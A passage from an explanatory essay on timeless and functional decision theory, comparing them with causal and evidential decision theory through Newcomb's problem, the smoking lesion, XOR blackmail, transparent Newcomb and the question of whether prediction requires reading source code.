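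Carl can give the fatalist the same reply. It shows that what you do makes a difference to what comes later, which he never doubted. He doubts that his choice is relevant to a box that someone has already filled. The crystal gives Fiona no reason to expect a full box either. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they connect each moment to earlier ones as well as later ones, so a world in which she chose differently would also need a different past. But she can't infer from this which parts of the past would be different. She expects a full box because the predictor modelled her decision function. If the predictor had looked only at her eye colour, the laws of nature would connect past and present just as tightly, but she would take both boxes.

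### What the name could mean

Yudkowsky doesn't explain the name in the 2008 posts or in his 2009 summary of the theory, so its origin can only be inferred, and several explanations are plausible.

In its simplest sense, "timeless" means that the output of an abstract computation has no date. Yudkowsky's manuscript "Timeless Decision Theory" calls causal graphs with a node for such an output "timeless decision diagrams", although the physical events in them still have dates. He also calls the output "Platonic", after Plato's view that abstract things exist in a realm of their own, but he doesn't claim that such a realm exists.

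On a second reading, "timeless" means that the theory's verdict doesn't depend on when the agent considers the problem. The manuscript calls this property time-invariance, and Carl lacks it. Suppose that on the evening before the predictor studies him, someone offers to bind him to one-boxing. The commitment would cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing, so Carl expects $990,000 with it and $11,000 without it. He would give up as much as $979,000 of his winnings for it. Once the predictor has filled the box and left, he would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the commitment. Only the time has changed, since the prizes are the same and he has learned nothing that he didn't expect. Fiona favours one-boxing on both occasions and wouldn't pay to make the commitment or to get out of it.

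This reading suits functional decision theory (FDT) better than timeless decision theory (TDT). In counterfactual mugging, before the coin is tossed, a TDT agent wants to be someone who pays on tails, but it refuses to pay once it has seen tails. One could say that time alone doesn't explain the change, since the agent has also learned the result of the toss. Still, TDT's earlier and later verdicts conflict, while FDT recommends paying on tails both before and after the toss.

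Chris_Leong offers a third explanation, that these theories work out what an imaginary agent "at the start of time would pre-commit to doing in the current situation". The start of time here means before the agent has observed anything, so the explanation doesn't require the universe to have had a first moment. Such an agent hasn't seen the coin land, so it would commit to paying. The explanation therefore fits FDT, which Chris_Leong counts among the timeless theories, but not TDT, which doesn't pay in this problem. It is also a reader's explanation, written long after Yudkowsky chose the name.

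The first reading has the most support because it is true of both theories and identifies the one thing that TDT adds to a causal graph. Yudkowsky's summaries of the theory are also about computations and their outputs, and don't mention the nature of time. His interest in physics may still have influenced the name, since he was using "timeless" in the titles of his posts before he published the decision theory, but that would only explain why he thought of the word.

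A serious philosophical worry close to the misreading concerns computation. If Fiona's choice and the predictor's forecast depend on the same function, there must be a fact about which function each computes. A critic may doubt that physics alone settles this, since people can describe one physical process as carrying out many different calculations. No theory of time would resolve that doubt.

### Newcomb's problem in two kinds of time

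FDT doesn't rest on a view about time, because changing that view wouldn't change its advice. The only inputs to Fiona's formula are her probabilities, her graph, her observations and the utilities of the outcomes. She doesn't have to say whether time flows or whether the future exists.

Suppose first that Isaac Newton was right that time passes at the same rate everywhere in the universe. Suppose also that only the present exists. The predictor models Fiona on Monday and fills the box, and she chooses on Tuesday. Her graph and expected payoffs are the same as in the standard problem, so she one-boxes.

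Now suppose she lives in a block universe, where Monday and Tuesday are two regions of one four-dimensional whole. The predictor models her in the Monday region, and she chooses in the Tuesday region. The model is as accurate as before, the forecast and her choice still depend on her decision function, and the amounts at stake are still $1,000,000 and $1,000. The calculation is therefore the same, and she one-boxes again.

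Carl takes both boxes in both universes. If his disagreement with Fiona were about the nature of time, switching from one kind of time to the other should change at least one of their answers.

Other discoveries in physics could change Fiona's answer by changing her inputs. If choices turned out to depend so heavily on chance that no predictor could do better than 50%, she would take both boxes. A working time machine might require a different graph. But these discoveries would be about how well someone can predict her and what depends on what, and Eve and Carl would have to consider them too.

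### Why dates still matter

A related mistake is to think that a "timeless" agent ignores the order of events. Yudkowsky keeps events in their ordinary order within the crystal, and Fiona often needs to know that order to draw her graph.

Suppose a predictor models an agent on Monday, while she still follows CDT, and leaves the opaque box empty, not foreseeing that she will change her mind. On Tuesday she adopts FDT, and on Wednesday she chooses. Under FDT she should take both boxes, because the prediction depended on how she reasoned on Monday and would have been the same whatever her new decision function output. If the predictor had instead modelled her after she adopted FDT, then under FDT she should take one box. An agent who ignored dates couldn't tell these cases apart.

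Dates help less when two agents reason about each other. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai describes a tournament in which the program you submit plays a prisoner's dilemma against a TDT program. Two cooperators get 5 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one side defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The opposing programs assign equal probability to facing a TDT program, which will make the same choice they do, and a CDT program, which will defect regardless. They cooperate because that gets them 2.5 points on average, while defecting gets them 1. You therefore do better by submitting a CDT program, which defects and gets 6, than a TDT program, which cooperates and gets 5.

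Yudkowsky asked in reply what would happen if the TDT programs instead adopted a policy of defecting against any CDT program, to discourage you from submitting one. Your choice depends on how you expect them to respond, and their policy depends on how they expect you to choose. One side has to settle on a plan first and the other has to adapt, but the order of events in physical time doesn't determine which side goes first, because each can work through the other's reasoning in advance. Yudkowsky called this the problem of "who acts first" and listed it as open. Some researchers now speak of "logical time", meaning roughly the order in which agents reach their conclusions. In a comment on Chris_Leong's post, the user jessicata describes an agent that commits to a policy early in logical time, so that even a predictor with little computing power can tell what it will do. TDT has no rule for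 deciding which of two such agents is earlier.

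## The difference from evidential decision theory

Fiona shares Carl's view of causation and can hold any view of time, yet in Newcomb's problem she takes one box and he takes two. Eve, who follows EDT, also takes one box, and she and Fiona would both cooperate with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who knows only these two problems could easily conclude that FDT and EDT are the same theory.

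A 1978 comparison of Newcomb's problem with a problem about smoking, by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, encourages this conclusion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can two-box and smoke, as CDT advises, or one-box and refrain, as EDT advises, but can't consistently one-box and smoke. If that were right, every consistent one-boxer would have to side with EDT.

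The wording of the 2010 manuscript also makes the misreading more likely. Yudkowsky writes that the timeless procedure evaluates "expected utility conditional upon the output of an abstract decision computation". EDT conditions on acts, so a reader who knows the standard vocabulary may take TDT for a kind of EDT that conditions on a computation instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the confusion in the opening pages of their paper. They grant that cooperating with a twin is nothing new, since EDT recommends it too, but say that FDT reaches the same recommendation by a method more like CDT's.

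### Learning an output and setting it

Eve treats her act as evidence, so she revises every belief it bears on, including beliefs about her own past and motives. Fiona intervenes on the output of her decision function, so she does not revise those beliefs.

Yudkowsky had already described Fiona's procedure in a 2009 forum post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. The formula in the post intervenes on the output, which cuts the output off from everything that led to it. The manuscript's "conditional upon" comes from an informal summary, where Yudkowsky says he is postponing the formal statement.

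The post replies to Gary Drescher, who had given an example of what can go wrong without the cut. Suppose an agent can take a prize worth $6 or a prize worth $7. It works out the value of the $7 prize and then considers the other one. "I always take the best option," it reasons, "so if I take this one, it must be worth at least $7." But that prize is worth $6, so the agent has contradicted itself. An onlooker who saw the agent take the $6 prize would be right to suspect that it was worth more than it seemed. The agent can't use that inference to decide, because it needs to know what each prize is worth before it chooses. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason TDT is "a causality-based decision theory".

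Yudkowsky and Soares turn the same difficulty into a decision problem. An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose Eve is almost sure that she will take the $1. She would then treat taking the $100 as evidence that a ray had hit her and that she would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, as she expected. Carl and Fiona take the $100, because choosing it doesn't cause a cosmic ray to strike.

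Yudkowsky and Soares object that Eve's choice depends on what she already believes she will do. She started with a belief about herself that one could call strange, and she would have taken the $100 if she had expected to. If she is completely certain of taking the $1, she can't evaluate the alternative at all, because conditioning on an event with probability zero is undefined. Carl and Fiona don't have this problem, since they can set a variable to a value they are sure it doesn't have.

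Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* places TDT closer to CDT than to EDT. Its abstract describes the theory as an extension of causal decision networks. Yudkowsky later notes that some people call any decision theory causal if it uses inherently causal language, and that TDT is causal by this definition. If TDT has to be classed under one of the two older theories, CDT is therefore the better choice, although standard CDT does not intervene on abstract computations as TDT does.

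### The smoking lesion

The problem that Gibbard and Harper compared with Newcomb's is now usually presented as the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In its imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

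Eve refrains from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares show that her model of Newcomb's problem fits this one if they rename its parts, with smoking in place of two-boxing and survival in place of a full box. Her scores are therefore the same as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. She refrains because it would be much better news, not because she thinks it protects her. David Lewis called this an irrational policy of "managing the news".

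Carl smokes because his act has no effect on the lesion or the cancer. Fiona smokes too, because whether she gets cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision function. The forecast in Newcomb's problem does depend on that function, because the predictor, unlike the lesion, examined how she decides.

Her calculation is more complicated than Carl's, because the lesion works by changing what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that Fiona values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at minus $1 if she doesn't. Her preferences are an input to her decision function, so her model contains one output for each set of preferences, and she can't tell by introspection which one will control her act. Let *p* be the probability that she has the lesion, and *q* the probability that she would smoke without it. In the case where she does have the lesion, she intervenes on the output that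 goes with it. Her two scores are:

Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of survival, with survival worth $1,000,000, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance. The terms for the case without the lesion are the same in both lines, because Fiona is not setting the output that would apply there. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000, where *p* is her probability of having the lesion, so she smokes whenever *p* is above zero. If *p* is 20%, she expects to gain $200 by smoking.

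So Fiona one-boxes and smokes, which Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could do. In 1969 Robert Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, had challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from problems like the smoking one. Yudkowsky's first answer, in the manuscript, uses only Carl's standards. Carl would pay to bind himself to one-boxing before the predictor studies him, but he would have no reason to bind himself not to smoke, because the commitment wouldn't remove a lesion. So even a causal decision theorist has to treat the two problems differently when deciding whether to commit in advance.

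### The tickle defence

This problem is nevertheless weak evidence against EDT, because a careful evidentialist can justify smoking. The philosopher Ellery Eells showed this in the early 1980s with an argument now known as the tickle defence. The lesion affects people's choices by making them want to smoke. If Eve notices this craving, the "tickle", she already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking adds no further evidence, so EDT lets her smoke if she enjoys it.

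Yudkowsky illustrates the defence with chewing gum instead of smoking, so that readers don't have to set aside the fact that smoking causes cancer. In this version, a gene makes people want to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. An evidentialist who looks only at the whole population avoids gum, because chewing it suggests that she has the gene. But if she has noticed her own taste for gum, she already knows that she probably has the gene, so she chews and cuts her risk from about 99% to about 89%.

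Eells also considered agents who can't detect their own desires. Such an agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, and reconsiders, repeating this until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that it might never stop changing. According to Eells, an evidentialist who reasons this way takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which matters more for the comparison with FDT. Once she knows which way she is inclined, she knows roughly what the predictor saw, so taking the second box as well gains her $1,000 without giving her further evidence that the first is empty.

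Eve therefore agrees with Fiona about Newcomb's problem only if she doesn't use the defence, and about smoking only if she does. An evidentialist could get both of Fiona's answers by using the defence only in the smoking problem, but Yudkowsky points out that she would then need a reason for not using it in Newcomb's problem.

TDT itself relies on something like the tickle defence. In the 2009 post, Yudkowsky says that a TDT agent takes its own preferences as known before it sets its output. If it wants to smoke, it already has that evidence about the gene, and its choice adds none. He adds that the theory, as he had formulated it, doesn't cover an agent that can't observe its own preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares later had to deal with this kind of agent, which is why Fiona's calculation needs two possible outputs.

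Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that the smoking lesion treats EDT unfairly. If Eve lives among other people who follow EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion, and the beliefs the problem assigns to her are false. Her beliefs could be accurate only if the people around her decided differently and she didn't know it. Yudkowsky had noticed the same flaw in the chewing-gum problem. In a population of causal decision theorists, or of evidentialists who use the tickle defence, everyone would start chewing gum as soon as the medical statistics appeared, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused", say they discuss it only for its historical importance, and advise philosophers to abandon it.

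### XOR blackmail

They rest their case against EDT on a problem that the tickle defence can't solve. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest, and who in this version never errs, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter. In the letter, the predictor asks her for $1,000 and explains that it was sent only because exactly one of two things is true: either the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", one or the other but not both.)

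The letter arrives. Should she pay? There are four possible cases:

| | An agent who would pay | An agent who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Gets the letter; loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Gets the letter; loses $1,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Let *p* now be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. Someone who would pay can expect to lose p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, while someone who would refuse can expect to lose only p × $1,000,000. If one house in a hundred has termites, those amounts are $10,990 and $10,000. Being willing to pay therefore costs $990 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely.

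Eve still pays. She has received the letter, so she knows that one of the two statements is true. If she pays, the house must be free of termites, and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000. Paying is therefore much better news than refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone who can predict Eve can exploit this to get money out of her, by arranging for her payments to coincide with good news.

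Fiona refuses. In her model, her function's output on receiving the letter affects whether the letter comes, because the predictor takes her response into account, but it doesn't affect whether the house has termites, which is already settled. If she pays, she gets the letter when the house is sound and loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she gets it when the house is infested and keeps the money.

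Carl also refuses to pay, but he and Fiona disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose the letter has come and the house has termites. Carl says that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. The infallible predictor would then have been wrong. Fiona says that if she had paid, she would still have had termites but would not have received the letter.

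Despite the problem's name, the letter contains no threat. The predictor didn't bring the termites, can't take them away, and doesn't promise to do anything if the agent refuses. Fiona's refusal therefore doesn't show how she would respond to a real threat.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents an earlier version, called "Evidential Blackmail", with much larger sums. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent sends it a message on the same terms as the termite letter and asks for $100 million, which an agent following EDT pays. An agent that would pay expects to lose $100.2 million, while one that would refuse expects to lose $0.6 million.

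The tickle defence fails here because Eve pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly. She also pays if she follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule that an agent should choose only what she would still prefer once she was sure of choosing it. When Eve is almost certain that she will pay, she still regards refusing as terrible news. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she will stop only if she is made so sure of refusing that she gives paying a probability of zero and can't consider it. They object that a theory that works only when someone else has already picked the right act can't be the correct theory of rational choice.

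Evidentialists can reply with an argument from results, as they often do when they point out that one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem rich. Such an argument seems to support Eve here as well. Among people holding one of these letters, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is a leading defence of EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite it for problems in which EDT does better than CDT. They also credit Ahmed with a criticism of CDT similar to their own complaint about Carl and the random coin in Death in Damascus.

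That comparison is accurate, but the predictor chose who would be in each group. It writes to payers only when their houses are sound and to refusers only when theirs are infested. If it wrote to everyone, the payers would have termites as often as the refusers and would be $1,000 poorer. The comparison would be persuasive only if paying made a sound house more likely, and nobody in the dispute thinks it does.

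An evidentialist can answer that Eve should use all her evidence, and that she can't reason as if the letter hadn't come. But before any letter arrives, Eve can see that payers do worse on average, and with termites in one house in a hundred she would spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. She and Fiona disagree only once she has the letter. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how an agent should treat an observation she might not have made if she were disposed to respond to it differently.

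### Two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*. As before, it is right 99% of the time. The agent sees $1,000 in the first box and $1,000,000 in the second. In this version, Eve is the one who takes the extra $1,000.

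Eve takes both boxes. She left the $1,000 behind in the original problem because one-boxing was evidence that the opaque box was full. Here she can see that it is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence. Two-boxing gets her $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets her $1,000,000. Carl makes the same comparison and also takes both.

Fiona takes one box because she uses the observation differently. Her decision function takes what she sees as an input, so it can have one output for a full box and another for an empty one, and her model has a separate variable for each output. When she sees the full box, she learns that she is working out the full-box output. She intervenes on that variable and leaves the empty-box one alone. She doesn't rule out the possibilities in which the box is empty.

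She then works out what depends on the full-box output. The forecast depends on it, because the predictor asked what she would do on seeing a full box. The contents of the box depend on the forecast, and what she sees depends on the contents. What she sees determines which of her two outputs she will act on.

Suppose she sets the full-box output to one-boxing. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and she sees the million and takes it. With probability 0.01 the predictor makes a mistake and leaves the box empty. She then acts on her empty-box output instead. Let *q* now be the chance that this output is two-boxing, which would get her $1,000. Her total is:

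0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Now suppose she sets the full-box output to two-boxing. With probability 0.01 the predictor makes a mistake and fills the box, and she leaves with $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 it leaves the box empty, and she again acts on her empty-box output. Her total is:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The 2017 paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00".) An agent who sees an empty box gains nothing by leaving the $1,000, so *q* should be 1. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000, though one-boxing would be far ahead for any value of *q*.

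Although Fiona sees that the box is full, she treats two-boxing as something that mostly goes with an empty box. Many people find this absurd, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that two-boxing is the more common answer. They reply that Eve and Carl would both bind themselves to one-boxing if warned about the problem in advance, and that almost everyone inclined to take both boxes finds the second one empty. They add that Eve would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the money makes her take both boxes and the predictor knows it, and they find it alarming that a theory of rational choice should lead an agent to pay to avoid accurate information. Leaving $1,000 behind in plain view is still odd, but these replies show that Eve can't avoid that oddity without taking on others.

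TDT gives the same answer as FDT in this problem, although it updates on what it has seen. Yudkowsky's 2009 post includes a special rule for facts that depend on the agent's own output. Even if the agent already knows such a fact, it recalculates what the fact would have been if its output had been different. He applies the rule to a stranded hitchhiker problem, which he and Soares later showed to have the same structure as the problem with two full boxes. The rule doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the agent's output.

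The three theories recommend the following:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Transparent Newcomb | Two-box | Two-box | One-box |

The EDT column assumes that Eve doesn't use the tickle defence. If she used it, she would smoke and, if Eells was right, two-box in Newcomb's problem. The FDT column differs from both of the others, so FDT can't be EDT under another name. It also can't be a policy of copying EDT in some problems and CDT in others, because its answer in the last row differs from both of theirs.

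### Evidential versions of the theory

There is still some truth in the misreading, because one can build an evidential theory very close to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that some supporters of FDT hope to replace the intervention in its formula with conditioning, so that an agent would ask how good things are on the supposition that its function has a certain output. They call this "an evidential version of FDT". They don't adopt it because nobody has defined the conditional probabilities it needs. All but one of the suppositions would be logically impossible, and ordinary probability theory doesn't define conditioning on a logical falsehood.

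When Yudkowsky summarised TDT on LessWrong in 2009, Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky seemed to have specified a "causal" timeless theory, whereas Dai's own could be described as "an 'evidential' TDT". In Dai's version, an agent supposes that its program is logically equivalent to a certain strategy, which assigns an action to each possible input, and works out how good the world would be if that were so. Dai thought this was simpler and asked what advantage the causal approach had. One answer was that the causal approach lets the agent ignore whatever influenced its decision. Another participant suggested that the two approaches might not differ for agents that don't update on their observations.

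MacDermott and colleagues came close to the same conclusion in 2023, after separating two features that FDT combines. The first is how an agent works out an option's expected results: by conditioning on the option, by intervening in a graph of physical causes, or by intervening in a graph that also includes logical dependence. The second is whether the agent updates on its observations before scoring its options. They call theories that do this "updateful" and theories that don't "updateless". These choices can be combined freely, which gives six theories. Ordinary EDT is updateful and FDT is updateless, so comparing Eve directly with Fiona changes both features at once.

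The choice in transparent Newcomb depends on the second feature, whether the agent updates on its observations. Every updateless theory one-boxes there, including an updateless form of CDT, which still defects against a twin. A form of FDT that updates takes both boxes, as Eve does. MacDermott and colleagues think that this updateful FDT would still disagree with EDT about XOR blackmail, so updating doesn't account for the whole difference between the theories.

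Updateless EDT is the closest rival to FDT. An agent using it conditions on having a certain decision rule, such as "refuse if the letter comes", without first limiting itself to worlds in which the letter has come. The agent one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin. It also refuses to pay when the termite letter comes, because people with the refusing rule lose less on average and are no more likely to have termites. It handles the cosmic ray too, provided the ray changes only the act and not the rule behind it. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT".

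Updateless EDT also has a practical advantage. In principle, an agent could apply it by observing how people with different decision rules fare, whereas nobody knows how to discover the graph of logical dependence that Fiona needs. This is a more serious challenge to FDT than the misreading. Even someone who accepts that FDT gives better advice than ordinary EDT needs a reason to accept FDT's hardest unsolved problem when a simpler theory gives nearly the same advice.

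A supporter of FDT can reply that conditioning brings back some of Eve's problems. An agent who is certain which rule it follows gives every other rule a probability of zero and can't evaluate it. Its records may also contain accidental correlations. If a lesion works by changing the decision rules of the people who have it, then having the smoking rule is a sign of the lesion, and an updateless evidentialist may refrain from smoking for the same reason Eve does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the two theories seem to disagree about the smoking lesion, but count it among the problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. Yudkowsky and Soares have little basis for objecting, since they recommend abandoning the problem. To justify FDT's extra requirements, its supporters would need a clearly defined problem in which it does better than updateless EDT.

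## Whether anyone needs to read source code

TDT and FDT don't require the predictor to read the agent's source code (the text of a program as programmers write it), or the agent to read its own. If they did, neither theory could apply to people, because nobody has the source code of a human being. The misconception is easy to form because the talk of functions, inputs and outputs can make FDT sound like a theory for computers.

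The predictor needs only a model that is right often enough, and the agent needs only a way to refer to its own decision. Soares and Fallenstein similarly call it "a common misconception" that problems like Newcomb's arise only when the predictor is perfect, for instance because it is a copy of the agent. But in their own blackmail problem, the researcher has the agent's source code, and they assume for simplicity that this makes the researcher's predictions perfect. A reader who remembers the example could easily forget that this was a simplification.

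### Where the source code comes from

Wei Dai's 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, opens by asking readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, containing all its memories and observations, and it must choose an output, Y. Any program that runs S on X as one of its steps will receive Y, and so will any program that uses different code with the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical universe as one large program with S somewhere inside it. The agent looks through this program for the places where its output makes a difference.

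Dai then writes counterfactual mugging as a few lines of Python code. The predictor is a function that takes S itself as one of its inputs, so in this example both the agent and the predictor have the agent's code. Even so, having the code doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Dai leaves the inside of the predictor function blank, and the agent has to judge how accurate the predictor is using a "mathematical intuition" that Dai assumes and doesn't explain.

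Later formal work strengthened the impression. In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong thread, one participant mentions studying small models based on proof search. An agent in such a model tries to prove statements like "if this program outputs 'one-box', the payoff is $1,000,000", which requires the exact text of the program and an exact description of its surroundings. The participant recommends these models because they are crisp and probably the easiest place to start. This doesn't imply that every agent must work this way.

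Another likely source of the confusion is games in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing whether to cooperate. You could submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Reading code is essential here only because the rules provide for it. Carl could submit the same program, since doing so would cause a matching opponent to cooperate.

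An early comment on Dai's post describes two people who each design an AI. The AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither can see the other's source code. The commenter couldn't tell whether they would cooperate. Hiding the code doesn't settle the question under FDT, because an AI could have other evidence that its opponent reasons as it does, such as knowledge of how the opponent's designer thinks.

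### What the predictor needs

A predictor who works from a mental model or notes on paper doesn't need to read source code. Yudkowsky and Soares also count a driver who can spot lies 99% of the time as a predictor, and that driver doesn't need source code either.

Yudkowsky argues that rough notes can replace an exact copy because a short calculation can reliably give the same answer as a long one. He illustrates this with the story of the mathematician Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5,050, without adding them one by one, since the numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101.

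A predictor can take similar shortcuts with Andy, the agent whose mind runs on a computer. Suppose the real Andy will choose in a room with green walls. The predictor simulates him in rooms of every colour except green, and 999 out of 1,000 simulated Andys take one box. Although no simulation exactly matches the real Andy's situation, the predictor can still be confident that he will take one box, because he has no reason to let the colour of the walls affect his choice.

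Yudkowsky's formal requirement is weak. The predictor's calculation must give "one-boxing" if Andy's reasoning leads to one-boxing, and "two-boxing" if it leads to two-boxing. When both conditions hold, Yudkowsky treats the two calculations as a single node in the graph, however differently they work inside. Andy still one-boxes if he isn't certain that the conditions hold, as long as he thinks it sufficiently probable.

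The match doesn't have to be perfect, either. Yudkowsky compares a fallible predictor to a standard test for prime numbers, which checks a number without searching for its factors. A number that isn't prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing ten rounds is below one in a million. The test takes little computation and can be wrong, but its result still depends on whether the number is prime. Yudkowsky thought a human might manage something similar with people. He would be sceptical of a report that someone could talk to a stranger for an hour and then predict their choice in Newcomb's problem with 90% accuracy, but he could be persuaded.

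David Lewis had already made much the same point about predictors in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He observed that a replica of a person could consist of beads on an abacus, marks on paper or the firing of neurons in someone's brain. Even a poor replica might have some predictive power, and the easiest kind to find is another person facing the same choice. Lewis favoured two-boxing however good the replica was, so he was not making this point to defend the one-boxing that FDT recommends.

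Having the source code isn't enough, either. Suppose a predictor has a complete printout of an agent's program but looks only at the programmer's name on the first page. The forecast would be the same whatever the program's output, so an FDT agent that knew this would take both boxes.

### What the agent needs

Fiona can include a variable for her own output in her model without knowing its value, just as someone planning an evening can write "if I decide to cook, buy onions" before deciding whether to cook.

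The self-reference looks more troubling when one writes it out in full. The variable stands for the output of FDT when it runs on Fiona's model, and the model contains that variable. It may seem that the model would have to contain a complete copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. But a name is enough to refer to something, just as this sentence can refer to itself without including a second copy of itself. Even a complete self-description needn't go on for ever, as the following instruction shows:

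Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

It is possible to write an instruction so that anyone who follows it produces an exact copy of the whole instruction. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code, and Yudkowsky and Soares have it in mind when they call the self-reference harmless. It shows that an artificial agent could have its own source code without any paradox. A person doesn't need the trick and can just think, "what if this line of reasoning ended in one-boxing?" Fiona, their example of an agent who uses functional decision theory, doesn't even need to know exactly which function she is running. In the smoking lesion problem, she can't tell which of two sets of preferences is controlling her choice.

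In one respect, Carl needs more self-knowledge than Fiona. Yudkowsky imagines that the predictor has filled the opaque box on 63 of the last 100 occasions, and that Carl, who hasn't yet worked out what he will do, gives it a 63% chance of being full. He can press a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full, for a return of $500. He calculates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses the button. But the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left the opaque one empty, so Carl loses his $100. To avoid this, Carl has to know before he chooses that he will take both boxes. Fiona doesn't need to know her choice in advance, because when she imagines pressing the third button she also imagines an empty box.

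Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to situations in which nobody reads source code. In one, an agent can pay $1,000 to vote and will receive $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. If all ten know that everyone in the group follows CDT, nobody votes unless they are already convinced that the other nine will. If all ten know that everyone follows FDT, each sees that the others are reasoning in the same way, and they all vote. Each agent needs to know something about how the others think, but doesn't need to read their source code.

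Their other example involves only one person, who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. Getting fit will take a few dozen sessions. Carl always skips, because going once is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting him to go to the rest. Fiona notices that she will face the same decision next week for the same reasons, so she expects to keep going if she goes today and to keep skipping if she skips. People do think about habits this way. The reasoning depends on the weeks being alike, though, and someone who starts going to the gym in January may have good reason to doubt that March will be similar.

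### How accurate the forecast has to be

Let *a* be the predictor's accuracy. If you one-box, you get $1,000,000 with probability *a*. If you two-box, you get $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the predictor is wrong, which has probability 1 − a. One-boxing is therefore better when

a × $1,000,000 > (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Adding *a* × $1,000,000 to both sides gives 2*a* × $1,000,000 > $1,001,000, so *a* has to be above 50.05%. A predictor who is right 51% of the time is good enough, since one-boxing is then worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000.

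Lewis gives a more general version. Let *r* be the small prize divided by the large one, which here is 0.001. One-boxing has the higher expected value if the average of the predictor's accuracy with one-boxers and its accuracy with two-boxers is above (1 + *r*)/2. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, that average would have to be above 55%.

Other problems have different thresholds. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma between an artificial agent and its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. They don't give its payoffs, but in their standard version two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while a lone cooperator gets 0. If the programmers match the agent's choice 90% of the time, the agent gets an average of 1.8 points by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. With these payoffs,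 cooperating is better at any accuracy above 75%.

Lewis worked out his threshold for evidential decision theorists, and it applies to Fiona only if all of the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling her decision. She considers *d*, the rise in the chance of a full box when her function outputs one-boxing instead of two-boxing. One-boxing is better if *d* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so *d* must be above 0.001. If the predictor's accuracy, *a*, comes entirely from modelling her, *d* is *a* − (1 − *a*), which again gives a threshold of 50.05%. If the predictor relies entirely on a trait that is only correlated with one-boxing, *d* is zero, and she takes both boxes even if the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

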